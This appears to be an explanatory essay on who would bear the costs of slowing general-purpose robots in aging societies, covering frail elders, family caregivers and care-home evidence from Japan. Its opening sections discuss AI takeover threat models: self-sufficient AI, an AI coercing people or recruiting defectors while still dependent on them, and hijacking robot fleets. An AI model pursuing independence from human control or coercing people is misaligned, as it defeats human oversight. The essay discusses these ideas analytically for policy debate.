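# Who would bear the costs of slowing robots in aging societies, and how much political weight they have

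## Why would anyone slow robots, and how would the cost reach people?

General-purpose robots can do many physical tasks in places built for people, such as kitchens, hospitals and warehouses, while a factory welding arm or a robot vacuum cleaner does only one. Companies have so far made general-purpose robots only in small numbers, many of them roughly human-shaped. A common argument for making more is that there are too few workers. The shortage is worst in societies with many old people and few young ones, where employers struggle to fill care jobs, among others.

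Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence would prefer general-purpose robots to arrive slowly. AI still relies on human labor for everything physical, and they think the world is safer while it does. Restraint here means any policy that deliberately slows the production or use of these robots to protect people from AI.

In an aging society, the cost of slowing robots would fall mainly on four groups. The first is frail older people, who need help with daily activities such as washing, dressing, eating or moving. The second is family caregivers, the relatives and friends who give that help without pay. The third is contributors, the working-age people whose taxes and social insurance payments fund most public care and pensions. The fourth is workers whose wages robots might lower, including care workers, who are paid to help frail people. Some workers in this last group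 might gain more than they lose if robots were slowed.

### An AI that still needs people

AI systems run on chips, which need electricity, cooling, repair and, after some years, replacement. People do much of the physical work in the quartz mines, power plants and chip factories that make this possible. An AI that killed those people or lost their cooperation would soon run out of power or parts. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues more generally that most physical ways of causing harm still depend on people, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate.

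At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, defined the point at which AI would no longer depend on people. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that sustain them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, it would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house its chips. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Cotra says that if AI systems killed everyone before reaching this point, they would destroy themselves too.

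The definition of self-sufficient AI depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If AI could operate robots in every power plant but people still ran the plants, the AI would not be self-sufficient. A society could therefore, in principle, hold back the robots even after AI was able to operate them. But Cotra expects the AI industry to automate its own supply chain as soon as it can, and thinks ordinary obstacles such as regulation and habit would delay this by a couple of years at most.

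People disagree about how soon the question will become pressing. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

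Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their brains, which are improving fast. Lee points to their bodies. He says human hands are dense with touch sensors and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor will never pay for itself. He also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines. And he thinks much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable.

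Dependence on people is also a weaker protection than it may sound. An AI could persuade or coerce some people into doing the physical work, and Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take effective control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. In the debate she guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile to do the 1 percent of the job that the robot cannot. A very capable AI could also avoid ordinary robots altogether by designing tiny self-copying machines, which a cap on humanoids would do little to block.

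The economic argument concerns speed. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how physical production might grow much faster once AI can do most mental work. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and claim no great confidence in its numbers. In the first stage, AI directs human labor. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them in real time and reorganize whole factories. The paper estimates that this could raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level, by multiplying gains of about 2 from better workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from office workers who switch to manual jobs. In the second stage, factories are fully autonomous and robots can build the factories that build more robots. The paper estimates that the robot population could at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.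 The last stage is nanotechnology, which uses very small machines and might cut doubling times to days or weeks.

A policy of restraint would try to stop somewhere around the stage of AI-directed human labor. Davidson and Hadshar write that none of the stages is inevitable, since people may choose not to continue. But they expect enormous pressure to continue, because cheap physical labor could relieve hunger and disease and would also make weapons. They also see speed as a safety risk, since many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure.

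The case for restraint is that it would gain time, and this case is stronger the sooner one expects self-sufficiency. Lee forecasts that robots will spread slowly anyway, so for decades restraint would prevent little danger and take away few benefits. On Cotra's forecast, both the danger and the lost benefits arrive soon. A harder case lies between the two, because robots might be good enough to help in a care home many years before they could run a chip industry alone. A policy that held back both kinds of robot would then deprive people of help long before the danger was near.

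### What restraint could consist of

A government could cap production. The most developed example is in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. It is subtitled Plan A and is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the United States and China would locate nearly all AI chips, move them into data centers that both sides inspect, and confine AI-driven industry to monitored special economic zones.

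The same agreement includes the robot cap. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favorable review on the forum LessWrong, quotes terms that let robot production grow no more than fourfold a year, limit the United States to 80 million robots in 2032, and set the price of a permit for one robot at about $200,000. That ceiling would allow roughly one robot for every four Americans, far more than there are today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearing in robot joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times what factories now make.

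Under such a cap, a care home could still buy a robot, but it would have to outbid a factory for the permit. If a robot works 4,000 hours a year for five years (both numbers are invented), a $200,000 permit adds $10 to each hour of its work. The reviewer thinks the real permit price would be higher, given the plan's other assumptions, and expects the cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-capita limit would shrink China's lead, while a limit based on existing stocks would preserve it. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

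Licensing and bans on certain combinations of abilities would regulate how robots are designed. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examined both in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* for RAND, an American research organization. Unlike Cotra, they mainly fear that a hostile state, a criminal or an AI out of human control could use a single software update to hijack millions of robots in homes and streets. They worry most about robots that combine free movement, dexterity and enough onboard computing power to run an AI as capable as a person.

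Their suggestions include keeping such AI out of the software that controls robots, allowing updates only at wired charging stations, and steering designers toward specialized machines. A regulator could ask makers to justify each ability they add to a robot. Robots that care for older people might have a limited range of motion and a weaker grip, so they do not pinch anyone while lifting.

Vermeer and colleagues found few if any comprehensive options for restricting combinations of robot abilities without endangering economic competitiveness, because whatever makes a robot more useful to its owner also makes it more useful to a hijacker. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they consider broad bans neither desirable nor feasible outside the most sensitive cases. For example, a care robot that helps someone out of bed, finds their glasses and makes lunch needs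 the same mobility and dexterity that worry them.

Limits on AI chips could also slow robots as a side effect, although a law passed for other reasons would fit the definition of restraint only loosely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would limit AI training and track chips. The main aim is to prevent an AI takeover, but the paper also lists mass unemployment among the harms that a halt would address. It is uncertain how much such a treaty would slow robots. Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic handling train on about 1 percent of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. The robotics models are short of data instead, so scarce chips would slow robots less than chatbots. However, developers produce some robot training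 data in simulation, which takes a good deal of computing power.

Very few people have proposed slowing robots outright so that AI keeps needing humans. Plan A would cap robots for several reasons, including to soften economic shocks and to slow the rebuilding of chip factories if the agreement collapses. The bluntest version of the idea is a single reader comment, which is weak evidence of a movement. On Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, an unnamed reader suggested banning humanoid and other dexterous robots so that computers would still need people to maintain them. The reader conceded a "huge economic cost" but thought it might be worth paying.

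Specialists mostly ask for measures milder than slowing robots. Coefficient Giving lists how to strengthen AI's reliance on people as an open research question. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a robot safety laboratory, want testing and technical research, and they name older and disabled people among those who could benefit from robots. They also give a reason to take any measure early. Once robots have spread through homes and hospitals, shutting down a fleet may mean sending someone to every site. Vermeer and colleagues likewise argue that designs and standards are cheapest to change while the industry is young.

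### Where workers are already scarce

Japan is the oldest large society, with about 29 percent of its people aged 65 or over. The share is close to a quarter in Italy and a little lower in Germany. South Korea is younger but is aging faster than any of them. Its share rose from about 14 percent in 2017 to more than 20 percent at the end of 2024, while the same rise took Japan roughly a decade. Official projections put South Korea's share at around 40 percent by 2050.

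Older populations need more care, but the younger generations who could provide it are smaller. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need about 2.4 million care workers in fiscal 2026, some 250,000 more than it had in fiscal 2022. Recruitment at home and abroad may have filled part of that gap since then, so the current shortage could be smaller.

### How a cost travels

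Economists use the word "incidence" for who ends up bearing a cost, regardless of who is legally required to pay it. With a payroll tax, for example, the employer may send the money to the government, but workers bear part of the tax if employers respond by offering lower wages. The cost of a robot permit would be passed on in much the same way. The manufacturer pays for the permit and raises the price of the robot. The care home then pays more for its robots or does without them, and the cost can pass to a resident, the insurance fund that pays for the resident, the fund's contributors, or a daughter who cuts her working hours.

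Slowing robots would mostly deprive people of benefits they would otherwise have gained, rather than take away something they already have. Suppose a man waits an hour for help getting to the toilet because nobody built the robot that would have come at once. He is no worse off than he was last year, and he may never learn that a policy contributed to his wait.

The economy as a whole could forgo very large gains. A separate RAND analysis compares a world in which AI only assists workers with one in which it can replace them completely. The second world's economy grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). Over ten years, the average gap would leave it more than 40 percent larger. The estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that advanced AI turns out safe, which is in doubt, and covers all kinds of AI, not just robots.

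Restraint would cost frail people, families and contributors little if robots could not have done the work during the delay anyway. An interviewee in Nautilus' *Are humanoid robots the end of human work* warned that humanoids able to run and do backflips still could not tie a sneaker or chop vegetables, and thought it very unclear when they would do the work that people do. Robots are improving, so these examples may soon be out of date. The length of the delay matters as much as its strictness, and its timing matters too, because two years of restraint would cost almost nothing before robots are useful but could cost a great deal afterwards.

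### An invented example: 100 hours of care

In an invented example, the people of a small town want 100 hours of care a week at $20 an hour. At that price, care workers supply 90 hours and robots supply the other 10. Restraint on robots then removes those 10 hours. For simplicity, care workers receive the full price of their hours as pay.

What happens next depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly a quantity responds to a price. Let the elasticity of demand be 0.5, so that when the price rises by 1 percent, people want 0.5 percent fewer hours. Let the elasticity of supply also be 0.5, so that when pay rises by 1 percent, care workers offer 0.5 percent more hours. Starting from 100 hours wanted and 90 offered, each 1 percent on the price removes 0.5 hours of demand and adds 0.45 hours of work. If x is the price rise in percent, the two sides meet where

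100 − 0.5x = 90 + 0.45x

which gives x = 10 / 0.95, or about 10.5. The price settles at about $22.11. Care workers put in 4.7 extra hours, people give up 5.3 hours that they would have bought at the old price, and the town gets 94.7 hours of care. (The sum treats supply and demand as straight lines. Curves with a constant elasticity give nearly the same result, 11.1 percent and 94.9 hours.)

If a public authority fixes the fee at $20, pay cannot rise, so no extra workers come forward. Workers still supply 90 hours and people still want 100, so 10 hours are missing.

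| | With robots | Without robots, price free to move | Without robots, fee fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and pay per hour | $20.00 | $22.11 | $20.00 |
| Hours from care workers | 90 | 94.7 | 90 |
| Hours from robots | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hours delivered | 100 | 94.7 | 90 |
| Hours wanted at that price but missing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Care workers' earnings | $1,800 | $2,094 | $1,800 |
| Total spending on care | $2,000 | $2,094 | $1,800 |

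When the price of care can rise, payers bear most of the cost, and most of what they lose goes to care workers. Payers spend an extra $2.11 on each of the 94.7 hours, or about $199, and $189 of that is higher pay for hours care workers were already working. The payers may be the frail people themselves, or contributors if public insurance covers the bill. Some frail people also go without care they would have bought at $20. People with little money tend to stop buying care first, even though they may not be the ones who need it least.

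When the fee stays fixed, slowing robots has little effect on payers or care workers. The burden falls on families, who supply some of the 10 missing hours without pay, and on frail people, who go without the rest.

The result depends heavily on how many new care workers higher pay would attract. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, as in a town where nearly everyone able and willing to do the work already does it, the price rises by about 17 percent and only 91.5 hours get delivered. With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by little more than 4 percent and the town gets 97.8 hours. AI itself could move a society toward the higher elasticity. Davidson and Hadshar expect many office workers to move into physical jobs once AI does their old ones, and some of them might take up care. The result depends just as much on how many hours robots could have done. If they could have done only 2 of the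 100 hours, the price rises by 2 percent with the original elasticities.

Real care systems fall between the two cases, though in the short run many are closer to the fixed-fee case. Japan, Germany and South Korea have long-term care insurance, which is compulsory public insurance against the need for help in old age. Governments there set most fees, or care providers negotiate them with the insurance funds, and revisions can take years. Until fees are revised, slowing robots could appear to save money. In the example, spending on care falls from $2,000 to $1,800 a week when the robots are removed and the fee stays the same, because spending doesn't include the unpaid hours that a daughter gives.

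## What would frail older people lose?

For an 88-year-old woman who lives in a care home and cannot stand up alone, a good robot could provide more hours of help, so that she no longer waits to go to the toilet. It could also improve that help, for example by turning her in bed often enough to prevent sores. And it could give her back some independence and privacy. She might wash with a machine instead of having a stranger wash her, or she might have stayed in her own apartment two years longer.

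If robots were slowed, a frail older person would lose whichever of these gains they would have brought during the delay. The evidence is strongest for quality of care, weaker for hours and weakest for independence, and nearly all of it comes from machines much simpler than a general-purpose robot.

### What simple robots have done in nursing homes

Japan has subsidized care robots for more than a decade, so most of the evidence is Japanese. The main study of residents is *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* by Yong Suk Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), published in Labour Economics in 2025. They surveyed Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022 about their robots, staff, management and quality of care. The study uses 265 homes that answered both surveys, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes*.

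The homes had three types of robot. Monitoring robots include bed sensors that warn staff when someone is getting up, and devices that let residents talk to staff and family. Transfer robots help staff lift and turn people. Some stand on the floor, and staff wear others like a harness. Mobility robots help residents move around, use the toilet or bathe.

Nursing homes that adopted more robots restrained residents less and had fewer pressure ulcers, the wounds that form when someone lies too long in one position. The link was clearest for monitoring robots, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. ITIF's *robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a commentary from another think tank, reports drops of 26 percent in pressure ulcers and 7 percent in falls at night. The 7 percent figure deserves less weight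 because the study's abstract and the Cato summary both list restraints and ulcers but not night falls.

A sensor could plausibly have these effects. Staff may restrain a confused man at night because nobody is free to watch him, and an alarm that sounds when he sits up gives them less reason to restrain him. Staff who spend less time checking on people who are asleep also have more time to turn those who cannot turn over on their own.

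Mobility robots were associated with more falls. The Cato summary suggests that vulnerable residents can put themselves at risk when they use new technology to move about more. A fall can break a hip, so this is a serious harm. But staying in bed would prevent falls, and the number of falls doesn't measure whether these residents would rather have moved less.

It is uncertain how much of this the robots caused. In a related study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an overlapping team (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) calls the earlier results correlational and not necessarily causal. Well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to provide better care. In 2017 data from 857 homes, Eggleston and colleagues found that homes with robots were more likely to have a human resources manager and to be trying to improve wages to keep staff. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston adjusted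 for management practices, size and location, but no survey captures everything that makes a good manager. The pandemic also began just after their first survey, and the homes supplied their own figures on quality. But the homes with robots had slightly frailer residents in 2017, which may have made their care look worse than it was.

Studies with stronger designs have focused on staff. Eggleston and colleagues compared prefectures that planned to subsidize many robots with prefectures that planned to subsidize few, reasoning that a home doesn't choose its prefecture's budget. *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* uses a stronger design still, a lottery in which 72 of 200 facilities in one prefecture won the right to a robot subsidy. Neither study measured sores, restraints or falls. Eggleston and colleagues did find that homes with robots had less trouble keeping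 staff, which is some indirect evidence of a benefit to residents, who tend to get better care from people who know them. On balance, monitors and lifting aids probably improve care somewhat, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

There is less evidence about hours of help. Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots looked after more residents, but they also had longer waiting lists. In the 2017 data, robots had no significant effect on homes' revenue growth. Eggleston and colleagues think this may be because the homes were already nearly full. Occupancy averages about 97 percent in the custodial homes, where most residents stay for the rest of their lives. Robots can't add beds to a full home, so they can only free staff time, some of which may go to other residents. In a Japanese government survey, 32 percent of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced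 their visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits spare sleeping residents some disturbance, but residents who are awake and lonely lose company.

Each of these machines, such as a bed sensor or a hoist, does one job. A carefully written law to slow general-purpose robots would leave them on sale. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND favor a steer toward specialized machines, which might even bring more of them. Under such restraint, frail people would therefore keep most of the gains found in the Japanese results, but they would forgo whatever general-purpose robots could add.

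### What general-purpose robots can do in care in late 2026

So far, general-purpose robots in care homes mostly keep people company. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) reports on a visit to a nursing home in Shenzhen, where a humanoid led residents through tai chi while other robots recited poetry and played Chinese chess. Residents seemed to enjoy it, but none of these robots was helping anyone wash, dress, eat or move.

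A contest in Beijing in the summer of 2026 showed the same division of labor. The organizers held the final in a real retirement community, and Beijing Daily's *Humanoid Robots Show Their Skills, Care Robots Their Specialties* (2026) describes humanoids there that danced, sang opera and played instruments. The care robot that drew attention had two arms and was built only to move people who cannot walk. It leaned forward, put its arms around someone sitting on a mock care bed, lifted them, turned and set them down on a chair. It can carry up to 90 kilograms. Its maker describes it as a prototype that had previously been tested only in the laboratory.

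Trials of more versatile machines are starting. The Japanese company Donut Robotics and Charm Care, which runs private homes for older people, have been testing a humanoid called Cinnamon since July 2026, according to the company press release *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026). Charm Care is investing 300 million yen in the robot maker. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (China Daily, 2026) reports that a company in Wuhan, China, planned to lend 100 humanoid housekeepers to ordinary households from the third quarter of the year. Exhibitors at the 2026 World Robot Conference showed robots folding clothes and tidying up, according to Wang's *Can Eldercare Robots Fill a Care Gap of 5.5 Million?* (2026). Wang thinks the commercial turning point may come when care homes, families and insurers can calculate what a robot is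 worth to them, and that making robots look more human may matter less.

Help with housework could be the first real benefit of robots for frail people, because a robot can do laundry without touching anyone. Someone who can still wash and dress but can no longer shop, cook or change the sheets might stay at home longer with a robot that does these chores. This is a guess, because the Japanese surveys cover people already in nursing homes and can't show whether robots would have kept anyone out of one.

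Physical care is harder because it has to go right nearly every time. A resident who cannot stand may need eight lifts a day, or 2,920 a year. Even a robot that dropped people only once in a thousand lifts would be unsafe, because it would drop that resident about three times a year. A robot that has completed a lift in a public demonstration may still drop people far more often than that.

More specialized machines could provide some of the independence people hope for. Eggleston and colleagues cite earlier research in which feeding robots let patients eat with less help and automated baths partly or wholly replaced the worker. At the Beijing contest, a 90-year-old man who walks with a cane tried on several powered leg supports and hoped they might let him stop using it. As with the bed sensors, a slowdown need not affect these devices.

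The effect on privacy is harder to judge. A robot that helps in the bathroom spares a person from being seen by a stranger, but it may have cameras and send data to a company. Eggleston and colleagues summarize research showing that nursing staff worry more about robots that bathe and feed people than about robots that lift them. People who receive care may feel differently. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* suggests in its title that they are more open to robots than others are.

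Frail people would lose a great deal from a five-year delay if robots that can bathe and dress them are three years away, but little more than some company and help with housework if such robots are fifteen years away.

### The case that they would lose little

Some researchers doubt that care robots help even when they work as designed. The most detailed account comes from James Wright, who spent seven months in a Japanese care home. Wright and Danely discuss this fieldwork in *Relatives and Robots*. Wright first watched how staff gave care without robots, then followed the home's trials of three robots: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a furry robot seal meant to comfort them; and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation. The makers had intended all three to save labor, but the home's director decided that none had saved enough, and the home stopped using them.

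"The care robots themselves required care," Wright says in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. Staff had to move, clean and start them, explain them to residents again and again, watch them during use and put them away. Wright concluded that the robots raised the home's costs and made care work less skilled.

In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, care staff in Canada reported that maintaining a robot and fixing its faults added to their routine. The robot could have eased their workload, but the units were too short of staff to make good use of it. If that holds generally, places with the worst staff shortages will benefit least from robots. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites earlier reports that about half of the facilities in Japan that bought robotic care equipment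 did not seem to use it effectively.

These findings are compatible with the better care reported in the surveys. The survey results were clearest for monitoring robots, which stay in place and need little attention from hour to hour, whereas Hug, Paro and Pepper all needed someone to fetch them and stand by. Wright studied one home, though in far more depth than a questionnaire allows, and the three robots predate today's AI models. The residents' reactions to Paro can also be read as more favorable than the staff's verdict. Earlier research found that Paro supported people with dementia and their caregivers, according to *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*.

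A general-purpose robot might escape some of these problems. If it could walk to the room, explain itself as many times as needed and put itself away afterwards, much of the extra work that Wright saw would disappear. Nobody knows whether it can do this reliably in a crowded corridor. If Wright's experience does carry over to the new robots, frail people would lose very little from a slowdown, and a sceptic about care robots would have no reason to oppose one on their behalf.

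A second objection is to the way people talk about aging. *From Triple Win to Triple Sin*, a 2017 essay by two Dutch researchers, describes a standard story in which an aging population is a looming disaster and technology saves everyone: older people get better care, governments save money and companies sell products. The essay finds three faults with this story. First, it justifies every technology for older people, so it offers no way to tell the useful ones from the useless. Second, it depends on an image of older people as weak and forgetful, and many reject products designed for somebody like that. Third, it gives supporters the moral high ground, so critics seem to be against helping the old.

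Someone who opposes restraint because it would hurt the frail could be repeating this story. The essay gives a good reason to ask for evidence about each machine before counting its absence as a loss. It is less persuasive about frail people, because its point about self-image applies mainly to the majority of retired people, who are still fairly healthy. A woman who cannot get to the toilet alone needs help, whatever anyone calls her, and objecting to the crisis story doesn't get her a care worker. The essay also draws on its authors' years in European innovation policy and presents little new data.

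Many people's strongest objection is that robots will replace human company. For someone in a care home, being washed and dressed may be the longest contact with another person all day. In *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, who directs research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, does not reject care robots, but fears that policymakers and care providers will treat technology as the answer to staff shortages and loneliness and stop investing in people. A person could then end up with a robot that is often broken or doesn't meet their needs, and no one to call.

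The limited evidence leans the other way. Lee and colleagues found that care workers shifted their effort toward "human touch" tasks as robots took over a larger share of other work. The Japanese case study of care equipment cites earlier research by the same team, in which long-term use of a transfer aid was associated with staff speaking to the person more often and with both smiling more. This makes sense, since it is hard for a worker with a sore back to chat while lifting someone. But the evidence covers machines that help a worker who is still in the room. If a robot can do the whole job alone, the home can choose not to send anyone.

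Current rules would not make homes choose company. Japan requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, while Eggleston and colleagues found that custodial homes average one for every 1.2 residents. A home with that average could cut its care staff by more than half and still comply. A government that wanted to protect human contact could set a minimum for it directly, and frail people would lose less than if the government held back robots. Holding back robots wouldn't guarantee company either, because where care workers are scarce, a resident without a robot may wait a long time for help at 3 a.m.

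### Why delay weighs most on people already in care

Most people who lose from a delay will live long enough to benefit once it ends. A 40-year-old contributor who waits five years for robots to make care cheaper may still make lower payments for decades, but a 90-year-old man who needs help to eat will probably die before he benefits.

A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose that people need care for 4.5 years on average and that they leave care at a constant rate, mostly by dying. The 4.5 years is an assumption, not a measured average. The share of today's group still in care after t years is then e^(−t/4.5), and the share who leave before a five-year delay ends is

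1 − e^(−5/4.5) ≈ 0.67

Two thirds of the people now in care would never see the end of the delay. On the same assumptions, two thirds of all the time that today's group has left in care would fall within it. Other averages and other delays give these shares:

| Average time in care | Gone before a 2-year delay ends | Gone before a 5-year delay ends | Gone before a 10-year delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
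| 3 years | 49% | 81% | 96% |
| 4.5 years | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 6 years | 28% | 57% | 81% |

This estimate's weakest assumption is that people leave care at a constant rate. Some die within months of first needing help, while others live with dementia for ten years, and the long-stayers make up most of the people in care on any given day. Suppose half of those who start to need care need it for an average of one year, and the other half for an average of eight. The overall average would still be 4.5 years, but eight in nine people in care today would be long-stayers, and the share who leave within five years would drop from 67 to 52 percent. The risk of dying rises with age, though, which pushes the share back up.

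The calculation also assumes that, without restraint, useful robots would arrive immediately. If they would instead arrive in three years, and restraint delayed them to eight, the 4.5-year average implies that about 49 percent of today's group would leave care before robots arrived even without restraint. Another 34 percent would never get a robot because of the delay, and the remaining 17 percent would get one five years late. Much of the loss would then fall on people who are healthy today and will become frail in the meantime.

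Frail older people would also be hard to compensate. A government can repay contributors later by cutting their contributions, but it can't repay someone who has died. It would have to offer frail people more human care during the delay, which requires workers who are already in short supply. The safety benefits may also come too late for them. More people now in care have a direct stake in restraint if the danger from AI is five years away than if it is 20 years away, when few of them will still be alive. Even then, many will care what happens to their grandchildren.

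### Who could buy a way around the shortage

If robots are slowed, a frail person with money can get care from people instead. A well-off family can hire someone to sit with their father at night, or move him to a private home with more staff. He may even prefer this, in which case he loses almost nothing, though his family has to pay for the care.

People who depend on public care mostly can't make up for a lack of robots by hiring more human help. A public nursing home in Japan has fixed fees, so it can't charge more in order to hire more staff. If richer families hire care workers because they lack robots, some of those workers will be newcomers, as in the 100-hour example, but others will leave homes that can't match the pay. A poorer resident could then lose some human help as well as going without the robot.

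Who loses from a delay depends on when it happens. New robots will probably be expensive, and the care homes trying out the Cinnamon robot are private. An early delay would mainly take robots from people who can afford an alternative, although poorer residents might lose a little if the robots would have freed care workers to work elsewhere. Poorer people would lose more from a delay once robots became cheap enough for a public care home or an ordinary apartment.

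Cheap robots could also harm frail older people, because a public insurer under pressure to save might give poorer people machines and leave human care to those who can pay for it. Someone who fears this could reasonably welcome slowing robots, but only if there is enough money and enough workers to provide human care. Otherwise, a frail person with no savings and no relatives nearby would get neither a robot nor a human carer.

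## What would family caregivers lose, and why would most of it fall on women?

When a frail older person can't get paid help, a wife, husband, daughter or son usually helps instead. If robots were slowed, these family caregivers would lose the time that robots would have saved them by doing some of the work at home or by letting care workers reach more people. Most family caregivers are women, and women make up an even larger majority of those who leave a job to give care. The size of the loss is uncertain because there is very little evidence yet that robots free time for families, though there is fairly good evidence that paid care does so for some.

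### How many people give care without pay

The OECD's *Informal carers*, which compares mostly rich countries, finds that 13 percent of people aged 50 and over give unpaid care, about half of them every day. Women make up 61 percent of these caregivers, and their share ranges from 53 percent in Spain to 73 percent in Latvia. About 60 percent of older people who receive care at home get it only from family and friends, according to Eurocarers' *Supporting informal carers of older people*.

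| | Caregivers | Share who are women | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, people aged 50 and over | 13% of the age group | 61% | about half give care daily |
| United States, care for adults of any age | 59 million | about 61% | 27 hours a week |
| United States, care for people aged 65 and over | 38.2 million | 55% | about 7.6 hours a week |
| Japan, all ages | 6.29 million | 63% | at least 30 days a year |

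The two American estimates of caregiving hours differ by roughly a factor of three. *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026), from AARP, an organization for people over 50, puts the total at 49.5 billion hours a year. That figure is hard to reconcile with AARP's own weekly average, since 59 million people giving 27 hours a week would give about 83 billion hours a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States* (2025) uses diaries of what people did on one day. On a given day, 28 percent of caregivers gave care, and those who did averaged 3.9 hours, which implies about 15 billion hours a year.

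The gap exists partly because the Bureau counts only care for people aged 65 and over with a condition related to aging. People may also overestimate their hours when they recall a typical week instead of keeping a diary. The diaries suggest that women, who are 55 percent of the Bureau's caregivers, provide about 59 percent of the hours, because they give care on slightly more days and for slightly longer.

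The Statistics Bureau of Japan counted 6.29 million family caregivers in October 2022, and 58 percent of them also had paid work. Almost half were between 50 and 64, when many people's earnings peak. South Korea is harder to compare because relatives who qualify as care workers can draw some pay from long-term care insurance, so any count of unpaid caregivers there depends on how it classifies them.

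### How a missing care worker becomes a daughter's job

Public care systems often cover less help than a frail person needs. Japan's long-term care insurance sorts people into seven levels of need, and each level has a monthly limit on subsidized home care. Above the limit, the family pays the full price or does the work. Public nursing homes mostly admit people in the top three levels, and about 250,000 people in those levels were waiting for a place in 2022.

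A shortage of workers can leave people with even less care than the limit allows. If an agency can't fill its evening shift, it cancels the visit, but the woman it was going to visit still needs help getting to bed that night, so a relative drives over. Statistics on paid care show one fewer visit but don't include the relative's help.

Countries that provide less public care tend to rely more on family care. The OECD's *How do countries compare in the long-term care provision?* (2025) identifies a group of countries with stricter eligibility rules, fewer public resources and greater reliance on unpaid caregivers. This doesn't show that less public care causes more family care, since governments may spend less where families already expect to do the work.

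Which relative provides care depends partly on what each one earns. Suppose a brother earns $30 an hour, his sister earns $20, and one of them has to give up ten hours of work a week. The family loses $300 a week if he does it and $200 if she does. Women earn less than men on average, so families that reason this way will choose the sister more often. Working fewer hours may then hold back her pay, which would make her the cheaper choice again when the next relative needs help.

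Family expectations can also leave women with most of the care, even when they earn as much as men. In Japan, families long expected the eldest son's wife to look after his parents. Wives also tend to be younger than their husbands and to live longer, so more wives than husbands care for a spouse.

Men's share of the work is growing in some places. Among Japanese people who left a job to give care, men's share rose from about 20 percent in 2012 to 25 percent in 2022, with nearly all of the increase before 2017. Figures from another Japanese survey, published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, show a larger rise, from 15 percent in 2010 to 35 percent in 2022, but they vary widely from year to year, dropping from 39 percent in 2017 to 19 percent in 2018. Men's share of all Japanese caregivers stayed at about 37 percent between 2017 and 2022.

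Women's share of eldercare providers in the United States shows no steady trend either. It was 56 percent in *Eldercare in 2011*, 59 percent in 2021–22 according to News-Press NOW's *Unpaid eldercare providers*, and 55 percent in 2023–24.

Many caregivers are old themselves. In Japan, 1.26 million were 70 or over in 2022, up from 1.10 million five years earlier, and about 60 percent of them were women. American caregivers aged 65 and over spend 4.9 hours providing care on the days they give it, an hour more than the average for all ages. About 28 percent of them look after a spouse or partner, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *38.2 million people provided unpaid eldercare in 2023–2024* (2025). A 78-year-old woman who lifts her husband several times a day may injure her back and need help herself.

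### What happened when governments expanded paid care

Women who provide a lot of care spend less time in paid jobs, but this alone doesn't show that more paid care would raise their employment, because a woman who has just lost her job may be the relative who agrees to help. The better studies look at what happened when a government changed how much care it paid for.

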